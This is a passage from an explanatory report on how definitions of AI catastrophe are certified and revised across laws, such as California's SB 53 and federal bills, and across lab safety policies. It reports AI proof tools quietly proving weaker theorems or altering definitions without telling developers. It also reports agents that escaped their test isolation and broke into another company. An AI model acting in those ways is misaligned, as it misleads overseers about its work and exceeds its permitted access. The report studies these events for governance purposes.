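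A smaller increase would have done less damage. The current mixture gives the residents 0.32, so they could raise their threshold to 0.32 without any effect. If they set it between 0.32 and 0.385, they would reject the current mixture, but the parties could negotiate another. Above 0.385, no mixture would be acceptable to all the parties.

One precaution is to choose a mixture that leaves everyone some slack. In this example, even the best mixture for this puts each stakeholder only 0.03 above their threshold. It runs the fast mode about 24% of the time, the audited mode 60% and the cautious mode 16%.

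A better remedy, though it costs money, is to improve the options. Suppose engineers speed up the cautious mode, raising the company's score for it from 0.2 to 0.4. A mixture of 15% fast, 60% audited and 25% cautious then gives the company 0.61, the regulator 0.755 and the residents exactly 0.4, so everyone accepts again.

Thresholds can also rise without an accident. Choo and colleagues note that people often judge a proposal against a reference point, such as the system already in use. If the residents get used to a score of 0.32, that may become their new minimum. Each improvement would raise the minimum again, and an operator who wanted to return to an older arrangement when money was short could find that everyone rejects it, even though they had all accepted it before.

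### The list of stakeholders changes

Under unanimity, a mixture is acceptable only if it lies in every stakeholder's acceptable set:

$$A = A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

A new member adds another set to the intersection, which can shrink *A* or leave it unchanged but never enlarge it. Suppose the three stakeholders have their original thresholds, and an insurer joins who rejects any mixture that runs the fast mode more than 10% of the time. The residents need at least 12.5% of the cautious mode, and the company needs at least as much of the fast mode as of the cautious one, so the fast mode must run at least 12.5% of the time. The insurer's demand, which might have looked modest on its own, therefore leaves no mixture that all four accept.

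Removing a member has the opposite effect. People who want a looser specification have a reason to remove strict members from the list, and people who want a stricter one have a reason to add them.

If an option needs a fixed share of approval to pass, newcomers can make a passing option fail or a failing one pass. Suppose the threshold is 60%. Six of ten voters accept option A, which passes, and five accept option B, which fails. Five newcomers then arrive who all accept B and reject A. Now A fails with 6 votes out of 15 (40%) and B passes with 10 out of 15 (67%), even though none of the original ten voters has changed their mind.

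A government could fix the list of people who have a say for several years and admit newcomers only at scheduled reviews. This gives engineers a stable target, but people on the list die or move away, and children grow up without having had a say. Listing offices instead of individuals helps a little, since a regulator stays on the list whoever runs it, but a new head may still bring a stricter threshold for what counts as a catastrophe.

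### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose three equally large groups must choose one definition of catastrophe, because there is only enough money to enforce one. They rank three possible definitions as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity officials | Mass deaths | Seizure of power | Mass discrimination |
| Democracy campaigners | Seizure of power | Mass discrimination | Mass deaths |
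| Civil rights lawyers | Mass discrimination | Mass deaths | Seizure of power |

Each of these rankings could have a sensible reason. The campaigners might put deaths last because other laws already cover them, and the lawyers might put a seizure of power last because they find it speculative.

As a definition of catastrophe, mass deaths beats seizure of power because the officials and the lawyers prefer it. Seizure of power beats mass discrimination with the votes of the officials and the campaigners, but mass discrimination beats mass deaths with the votes of the campaigners and the lawyers. Whichever definition is in force, two of the three groups would vote to replace it. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785.

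When three definitions form a cycle, whoever controls the order of votes can pick the winner, because the definition that enters last always wins. For example, if the first vote is between seizure of power and mass discrimination, seizure of power wins and then loses to mass deaths.

Requiring more than two-thirds of the votes for any change would stop this cycle, because each challenger gets exactly two-thirds, but the groups could not replace whichever definition they adopted first. The required share also has to rise with the number of candidates, since four definitions can form a cycle in which every challenger gets three-quarters of the votes. Requiring a fixed share of approval for each definition avoids cycles altogether because the groups judge each one separately, but they might approve all three definitions or none.

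The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that such cycles cannot occur if the options lie on a line and each voter has one favourite point, with support falling away on both sides of it. Definitions that differ only in the number of deaths could well meet these conditions. Suppose five committee members would set the size threshold at 50, 100, 1,000, 1 million and 800 million deaths. The median, 1,000, would beat any other number, because the three members who favour 1,000 or more would vote against a lower one and the three who favour 1,000 or less would vote against a higher one.

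The median is also robust to members taking more extreme positions. The member at 800 million could insist on extinction, and the member at 50 could drop to 10, without changing the median. It changes only if the middle member moves or another member crosses to the other side of it.

The three groups can't use this solution because it requires ordering the definitions along a line so that no group ranks the middle one last. Each of the three definitions is some group's last choice.

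Most real specifications vary in more than one respect. Even the basic guarantee has an outcome set and a probability limit. Suppose committee members rate specifications from 0 to 10 on breadth (how many kinds of outcome count) and strictness (how low the probability limit is). A company wants a narrow set with a loose limit, (0, 0). A civil rights group wants a broad set with a loose limit, (10, 0), and safety researchers want a moderately broad set with a strict limit, (5, 9). Each prefers the specification closest to its favourite. The table gives the distance from each favourite to three proposals.

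| Proposal (breadth, strictness) | Company | Civil rights group | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: (5, 3) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Q: (5, 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| R: (7, 3) | 7.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |

The company and the civil rights group vote to replace P with Q. The civil rights group and the researchers then replace Q with R, and the company and the researchers replace R with P, which is where they started. The votes cycle again even though every member has a single favourite and sensible preferences around it.

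Majority voting usually has no stable outcome when options differ along two or more dimensions. The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a stable majority choice then generally exists only if the voters' favourites balance neatly on opposite sides of it. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, when voters prefer options closer to their favourites and no stable choice exists, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other, including options that nobody likes.

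Real committees seldom wander that far, largely because their procedures prevent it. A committee could, for instance, allow amendments to only one feature at a time. In the example, the median breadth is 5 and the median strictness is 0, so the committee would settle on Q and stay there. R would still beat Q in a direct vote, but that vote would never happen because R changes both features at once. The researchers, who wanted a strictness of 9, would have good reason to dispute the procedure.

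### Harms the specification has no words for

An outcome set can contain only outcomes that the world model can describe. Suppose the grid controller keeps the frequency at 50 hertz by sending text messages that frighten people into switching off their heaters. The world model tracks power, inertia and frequency but has no variable for frightened customers, so nobody could have put them in *C*.

The same gap appears in practice in seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core program of an operating system that controls what all the other programs may do. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports a mathematical proof that seL4, correctly configured, stops confidential information from leaking between programs. The paper also warns that none of its formal models represents time, so the proof has very little bearing on timing leaks, in which one program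 learns a secret by measuring how long something takes. The models also leave out most details of caches, the small fast memories inside a processor. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that could use cache timing to steal secrets from a large share of the world's computers.

Klein and colleagues knew about timing leaks and could list them as an exception, but a new harm from AI might be one nobody has thought of. Ammann wants tools that check, while a system is running, whether observations still fit the world model, and that alert people when they don't. This should catch a grid that behaves oddly, but it would miss the text messages, because every frequency reading would fit the model.

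Lawyers take a different approach and end a list of harms with a phrase like "or any harm of comparable gravity". A court can apply that phrase after the event, but a verifier can't check it beforehand, so it adds nothing to the certificate. A scheduled review of the world model is probably the most practical protection, though it works only for harms that somebody has noticed.

### Pressure from those the limit binds

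A company that must stay below a limit on the probability of catastrophe pays for every precaution, while most of the benefit goes to other people, so it will often want a higher limit. An AI company can readily argue that a less careful rival will otherwise develop the technology first.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, criticise this argument, mainly as it applies to military AI. No public body has settled how much AI risk is tolerable. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set the limits instead, and have used a supposed arms race with China to justify accepting more risk. The looser limits could lead armed forces to adopt unreliable models that an enemy can exploit, creating the weakness the limits were meant to prevent.

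Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and later founded much of modern risk analysis. Starr worked during a real nuclear arms race and supported the use of the bomb, but he still held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and that society decides how much of it to accept.

They also describe how a limit can weaken without anyone announcing it. Traditionally, a safety case shows that a system meets a limit set elsewhere. Google DeepMind's framework instead uses safety cases to help set the limit, so the same company both sets it and shows that it has been met. The wording can also hide a change. Under an established engineering scale, a safety function at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, whereas a promise not to cause "large-scale catastrophe"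 includes no such number.

The race argument is sometimes correct. In an invented example, a developer could release a system now with a 1% chance of catastrophe, or wait until it has cut the chance to 0.1%. If waiting means that a rival releases first, with a 3% chance, then holding to the strict limit makes the world less safe. But the rival can make the same calculation. If each expects the other to be careless, both will loosen their limits and end up worse off than if they had both waited. The developer also supplies the 3% figure and profits if people believe it, so somebody independent should check it.

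In their April 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed the danger of autonomous AI as speculative, but the next year OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face. Their accusation against AI safety organisations is also too broad, since many of these groups campaign for binding limits that companies oppose. But the break-in, if anything, strengthens their main point, because a developer that can lose control of its own test is a poor choice to decide alone how much risk everyone else should bear.

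The obvious protection is to deny those bound by a limit the power to change it, and to require the consent of the people exposed to the risk before anyone loosens it. An agreement between rivals would remove the main excuse for loosening a limit, if each could check that the other was complying. Neither step should make loosening impossible, because a better world model may show that a limit was needlessly strict, and patients waiting for a new medicine could also benefit from loosening it.

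### Why loosening is cheaper than tightening

A certificate survives any change that only loosens the specification. Suppose the grid operator widens the permitted band from 49–51 hertz to 48.5–51.5 hertz. Any course of events that leaves the wider band must also leave the narrower one, so the new outcome set *C′* lies inside the old one and

$$P_M(C') \le P_M(C) \le e$$

Nobody has to do any work.

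Now suppose the operator adds a set *D* of further outcomes. The old proof has no bearing on *D*, but it isn't useless, because

$$P_M(C \cup D) \le P_M(C) + P_M(D)$$

The grid certificate proved a bound of 1 in 20,000, which is half the limit of 1 in 10,000, so engineers can keep that proof and only have to show that the chance of an outcome in *D* is at most another 1 in 20,000. If the original proof had only just met the limit, it would have left no margin for *D*.

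Narrowing the band to between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz is harder. The proof relied on the controller keeping the grid within a region *R* of states. If *R* includes states at 49.2 hertz, the engineers have to find a smaller region, and there may not be one. With the earlier figures, a loss of 1.5 gigawatts makes the frequency fall by 0.375 hertz per second. It reaches 49.5 hertz in about 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for 49 hertz, so the batteries have half as long to respond.

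Some changes loosen a specification in some ways and tighten it in others. For example, if a specification compares the AI with doing nothing, the operator might change the meaning of "doing nothing" from having no control system to keeping the old one. Outcomes that the old system would have prevented now count as the AI's fault, while outcomes that the old system would have caused may no longer count. The engineers need a new proof after such a change, whether or not people think of it as a tightening.

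A regulator can loosen a specification just by signing the change, but tightening it requires a new proof, which takes money and expert time. While the experts work, the operator has to switch the system off or run it without a valid certificate. Even if political pressure were equal in both directions, specifications would probably become looser over time. An accident can quickly reverse this trend, because voters don't much care what a proof costs.

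Operators can reduce the imbalance by proving more than the current rules require. Certifying a narrower band or a lower limit takes more work at the start, but it lets a regulator tighten the rules later without a new proof.

### What it costs to repair a proof

The seL4 team kept unusually good records of the work involved in verifying a kernel. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20, including the research and the tools. Klein and colleagues also reported how much work it took to restore the proof after the program changed.

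| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to restore the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local speed-up | About a day's work | 2 to 3 days |
| New command that combines existing ones | A day's work | Under 0.25 person-months |
| Single-use permissions for replies | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort |
| Interrupts and memory management | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years, or about 32% of the earlier effort |

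The size of a code change doesn't reliably predict how much proof work it requires. The reply permissions, for example, took little code but broke assumptions that the proof relied on throughout the kernel.

The team also added new guarantees, which is closer to tightening a specification. Proving that programs can't alter data without permission took 7.4 person-months, because the existing description of the kernel was already suitable. Proving that they can't read each other's secrets took 40.7 person-months. About half of that went on the new proof, and another 18.5 person-months went on rewriting the description of the kernel to make the proof possible and repairing the older proofs that this broke. Ruling out a harm can therefore take several times as much work when the existing description doesn't suit it.

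By late 2026, AI had made new proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. An engineer may therefore be able to ask for a new proof instead of repairing the old one.

Other systems address repair more directly. *ProofCoder* (2026) presents an AI agent that raised the share of successful proofs from 47% to 60% in its best configuration, at about half the previous computing cost. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that fixes a faulty compiler (a program that translates code for a machine) and then updates the proof that the compiler is correct. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) presents a model that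 writes proofs for seL4 itself, partly to save work as the kernel changes.

There is less evidence about how much maintenance these tools save. Benchmarks usually check whether a proof works once. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) instead measures how often a proof still works after someone reorganises the program without changing what it does, but its main comparisons cover only 21 to 25 short tasks. Ammann lists verified systems that "survive real-world change" among the ARIA programme's remaining goals.

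*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Shengyi Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a repair. The program was a garbage collector, which frees computer memory that is no longer in use. Its original proof assumed that older objects in memory never point to younger ones, but a new feature made that assumption false. Keeping the assumption would have made the proof easier but limited it to cases where nobody used the feature. OpenAI's Codex proposed a weaker assumption, that the program keeps a record of every pointer from an older object to a younger one, and Wang judged it to be right. A later check found the old assumption still in part of the specification.

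AI also creates a new way for a specification to weaken. The easiest way to repair a broken proof is to prove something weaker, and models sometimes do this without telling anyone. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) calls this the most concerning behaviour observed in the project, and it was discovered only while the main theorem was being proved. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a slower version. The developer used ChatGPT to look for proofs about a system of two water tanks, and a later comparison with the original outline found altered definitions, assumptions and claims. The proof checker had correctly accepted the result, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is the one the developer intended to prove.

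A sensible precaution is to let AI write the proofs but not edit the statements being proved. Wang points out that the statements and definitions are far shorter than the proofs, so people can realistically read them. Someone still has to judge whether a changed definition means what the stakeholders agreed to, and if the definition is of catastrophe, that judgement could reopen the whole disagreement over what counts as one.

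Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't help when the stricter claim is false. If the frequency falls below 49.5 hertz whenever a large power station fails, there is no proof for an AI to find, and the operator has to buy more batteries.

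## How laws and company policies have changed their definitions since 2023

Since 2023, legislators and companies have revised their definitions of AI catastrophe many times. A revision is stricter if it counts more outcomes as catastrophes or lowers the acceptable risk, looser if it does the opposite, and only clearer if it does neither. Many revisions are stricter in one respect and looser in another. It is harder to establish why a definition changed than how its wording changed, because negotiators rarely publish the concessions they exchanged.

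### California, from SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The final text listed several "critical harms", including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill didn't specify how many deaths counted as "mass casualties".

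Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes his reasons in its July analysis of the next bill. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He didn't propose a different definition of critical harm.

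Newsom then convened a group of experts. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener put their recommendations into SB 53. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, whereas SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish how they manage such risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the same shift from liability towards transparency in bills from New York and Michigan, and attributed it partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

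SB 53's own definitions changed a good deal over the summer. The table compares the July text with the September text that became law.

| Element | July 2025 | September 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 | Stricter |
| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, excluding falls in share value | Looser |
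| What counts as one event | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A "single incident" | Looser |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight | Looser |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft and any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, with no meaningful human oversight | Looser |
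| Reporting stolen or altered models | Always | Only if someone dies or is injured | Looser |
| Reporting loss of control | If it causes death, injury or financial damage | Only if it causes death or injury | Looser |

Press coverage of a definition tends to give the number of deaths it requires. SB 53 halved that number between its July and September versions, but most of the other changes narrowed the definition. An unsupervised agent's attack on a hospital that kills 60 people counts only under the September text. A year of small thefts by AI agents that adds up to $5 billion very probably counted in July, as a "course of conduct", but probably doesn't count now. Because each version covers outcomes that the other doesn't, a proof that a system was safe under the July definition would not have carried over to September.

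The changes to incident reporting mattered within a year, when OpenAI's duty to report the Hugging Face break-in depended on whether the agents had deceived their developer. Under the July 2025 wording, any financial damage from the loss of control would have been enough to require a report.

In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explains how legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Besides adding the new exemptions, they dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety organisations supported it.

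The halved casualty figure is not on that list because it made the law broader. Safety groups may have won it in exchange for the concessions, though this is a guess. Either way, it was a small concession for the companies. A lower threshold burdens a developer heavily if crossing it means a ban on release, as under SB 1047, but much less if it means adding a section to a published framework.

Legislators also made the law harder to update. The July bill would have let the attorney general redefine by regulation which developers it covered. The final law replaced that power with annual recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a new bill to change an outdated threshold.

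### New York adopts California's wording

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. She presented the result as a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states. The amendments adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50.

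The amendments also changed what prosecutors would have to show about causation. According to Gluck, the earlier text required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in it. If a terrorist used a model to build a weapon, the developer could argue that an attack was never a probable consequence of releasing the model, because hardly any of its users are terrorists. California's test, whether the model materially contributed to the harm, is easier to meet.

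New York therefore ended up with a stricter definition but weaker duties. The amendments removed the June bill's ban on developers releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Something similar happened in California, where the casualty threshold fell as the consequences became milder.

The New York and California legislatures had different bills and different lobbies, but they arrived at the same wording for their definitions within three months of each other. Their laws still differ on reporting and penalties. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines repeat offenders up to $3 million.

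### The federal bills of 2026

Federal legislators started from a wider idea of harm. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme through U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which mentions risks to civil liberties and labour markets alongside national security. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, one of the bill's defined terms covers scheming by AI systems and serious erosions of civil liberties and competition.

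The main proposals of 2026 used the narrower Californian approach. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how it differs from the state laws. The draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, whereas the state laws use a revenue test only to single out large developers. The draft also didn't require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident, and it made some safety incidents reportable even if they did no harm. But its list of reportable incidents left out cases where a model deceives its developers.

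In July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restored the single-incident requirement and the clause on deception. It uses California's thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, and it makes any loss of control of a frontier model reportable. If the bill had been in force, OpenAI would therefore have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in can't explain why the sponsors stopped requiring harm, because their June draft came before it.

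The FRONTIER Act also adds cyber weapons to California's list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This restores part of what SB 53 lost in September 2025, since a model that helps a human hacker build such a weapon would count again. The Act also changes the test for help with weapons from "expert-level" assistance to assistance that isn't publicly available, so a simple but secret technique would qualify.

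New evidence is a plausible cause of the changed definitions. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a shift in the American debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. The shift was most visible among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. A bill drafted that summer would probably mention cyber weapons, though the text doesn't give a reason.

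Pressure from new participants also shaped the bill. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the June draft, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Congressman Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill. Much of the argument was about whether federal law should override state rules. Bullock thought that the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its sweeping override made it worse than nothing. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July bill would override only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

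Whether federal law overrides state law also affects the definition of catastrophe. If it does, the whole country has one definition, which Congress can loosen in a single vote. If it doesn't, New York could return to its old wording, and a developer would have to satisfy both the federal and state definitions.

### Risk weighed against benefits

California's definition covers which outcomes are catastrophic but not how much risk is too much. The FRONTIER Act sets a non-numerical limit by requiring "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A less developed version of this test appeared earlier in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

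The bill's test differs from a fixed probability limit *e*. Suppose a model is expected to save 10,000 lives a year through better medicine, and has a 10% chance of causing an accident that year in which 50,000 people die. The expected loss is 5,000 lives, so the model passes the bill's test if every life counts equally. If *e* were 1%, the model would fail however many patients it saved. Techno-optimists should welcome the test because it counts the people who die waiting for a cure. People who regard mass death as a red line would reject it. The test also permits more risk when a developer's forecast of the benefits is more optimistic.

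Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license private evaluators, called independent verification organisations, to apply the test. Each would propose its own benchmarks and methods for judging whether risks are acceptable. An evaluator could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had approved turned out to fall short. Two evaluators could still reach different verdicts on the same model, and developers would have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

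The bill lets the department raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies are covered. If a cheap new method let small companies build dangerous models, Congress would have to change the law to cover those companies.

Even the sponsors' summary differs slightly from the bill. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) refers to "50+ deaths or serious injuries", while the bill requires more than 50. An accident with exactly 50 victims therefore meets the summary's definition but not the bill's, and a verifier would have to be told which threshold to use.

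### Harder duties at the end of 2026

On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs justified it by pointing to companies that write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. He had also cited developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

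*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

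SAFE would also move much of the specification out of the statute. Models would have to meet standards that the government sets, and a federal centre for AI standards could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. A limit on capability growth is easier to check in advance than a limit on deaths, because evaluators can measure a model's abilities before anyone gets hurt. But officials could weaken these standards without a vote in Congress.

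When lawmakers leave a definition for later, it can also take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal blueprint for using "severe risk" as the basis for its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability without defining the term. The institute compares the blueprint with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled.

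By December 2026, new bills had proposed much of what California gave up in 2024 and 2025. The July FRONTIER text includes annual audits, SAFE includes liability, and all three bills provide for blocking a release. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a fourth bill that revives SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. None of these bills is law, and SAFE has one Republican sponsor.

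### Europe's shrinking and partly restored list

The EU has kept its definition of systemic risk but changed how companies should apply it. The AI Act defines the term broadly, and a voluntary code of practice explains how providers of the most capable models can comply. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from nearly a thousand participants. The dispute was over which risks every signatory must assess.

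| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On a list for "potential consideration" |
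| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks |

The final code kept part of the first draft's coverage of threats to democracy. The first draft mentioned election interference and loss of trust in the media under persuasion, and the final code says harmful manipulation could undermine democratic processes. A company therefore has to assess whether its model could manipulate voters, but not automatically whether AI could help a government concentrate power without manipulating anyone.

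The March draft of the code angered civil society groups. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because the code neglected the public's access to reliable information. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained to the Commission that a code was narrowing a law legislators had already agreed on. This is a case of a specification's meaning changing while its text stays the same.

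Industry was unhappy for the opposite reason. In February 2025, senior executives at Google and Meta called the draft code unworkable or a step in the wrong direction. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, later complained that model providers had attended separate workshops with the drafters. Meta refused to sign the final code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most other leading Western developers signed.

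The shorter list is legally defensible because the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models, and even a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate. But the Act's explanatory recitals name harmful bias and discrimination among the risks to consider, so the drafters had a choice. They made it while companies were threatening not to sign. Bargaining probably explains most of the narrowing in March, and protests from civil society and parliament probably explain the partial restoration in July.

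### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It defined catastrophic risk as anything that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death to "many individuals". This included existential risk. The company tracked four dangers: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. A model would reach the critical level for persuasion if it could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests.

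The second version, from April 2025, replaced "many" with "thousands". The new wording is clearer but possibly looser, since a few hundred deaths could have counted as "many". The second version also replaced the four tracked categories with three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons and long-range autonomy to a second list for research.

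OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the danger through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The last condition fits a pandemic much better than a gradual loss of trust in elections. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion, and it changed what it considered catastrophic without new evidence that the harm had become less likely.

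The April 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to make sure that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Announcing a change is more honest than making it quietly, but the clause means that the risk a careful company accepts can depend on how its competitors behave.

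OpenAI removed persuasion from its own policy, but the law led it to cover manipulation again in the Frontier Governance Framework, the compliance document that regulators read. That document uses the same four risk categories as the European code. OpenAI has been rewriting its own policy since August 2026.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined catastrophe as large-scale devastation that a model directly caused and would not have happened without it. The second version, from October 2024, relied on more concrete capability thresholds, which are much easier to test for than devastation. One is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make weapons of mass destruction, and another concerns the automation of AI research.

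Anthropic later expanded its policy in one respect and narrowed it in another. In March 2025, it added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. In May, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it narrowed one of those protections so that the company's security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. The timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the requirement to what it could deliver, though it might also have found the original unrealistic.

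The biggest change came in February 2026, when the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were in place. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic added regular public reports on risk, and it now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. But Anthropic may now continue when it fails its own test, so it has loosened its specification regardless of how it defines catastrophe. This is the clearest case of competition causing a change, because Anthropic itself gave that reason.

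Google DeepMind mostly added risks to its list. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. In February 2025 it added an approach to models that deceive their overseers, and in September 2025 it added harmful manipulation and said more about models that might resist human control. DeepMind cited its own research on manipulation. It also had a legal reason to add that risk, since Google had signed the European code that summer and the code made manipulation one of its compulsory risks. The framework still refers to "severe" harm without giving a numerical threshold.

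### Which way the definitions moved

The table classifies the main changes. The causes are judgements based on dates, public statements and who gained.

| Change | Direction | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 to SB 53: prohibition replaced by disclosure, catch-all clause removed | Looser | Bargaining after the veto |
| SB 53, July to September 2025 | Mixed, mostly looser | Bargaining with business groups |
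| New York adopts California's text | Stricter definition, looser duties | Bargaining, and a wish for uniform rules |
| June federal draft to July FRONTIER Act | Mixed | New participants and bargaining |
| SAFE and MONITOR Acts proposed | Stricter duties | New evidence |
| European code, first to third draft | Looser | Bargaining |
| European code, third draft to final | Slightly stricter | Pressure from civil society and parliament |
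| OpenAI replaces "many" with "thousands" | Mainly clearer | Revision of its own framework |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | Looser | OpenAI's new criteria |
| OpenAI restores manipulation in a second document | Stricter | European law |
| Anthropic adds a threshold for state weapons programmes | Stricter | Advancing capabilities |
| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders | Looser | Cost or practicality |
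| Anthropic drops its unilateral promise | Looser | Competition |
| Google DeepMind adds manipulation | Stricter | New research, and probably European law |

Bargaining explains more of these changes than evidence does. Evidence has had more influence on what developers must do than on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The Mythos announcement and the agents' escapes in 2026 led to proposals for licences, inspectors and shutdown powers, but the FRONTIER Act's sponsors still used thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

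Those two numbers are the best evidence that definitions do not constantly change. They appeared in California's law in September 2025 and remained in New York's amendments and in a federal bill drafted after an unusually eventful period in AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, despite a sharp change in the political mood. Legislators save effort by copying a text that has already withstood lobbying, companies that operate everywhere prefer a single definition, and each new copy makes it harder to depart from the original.

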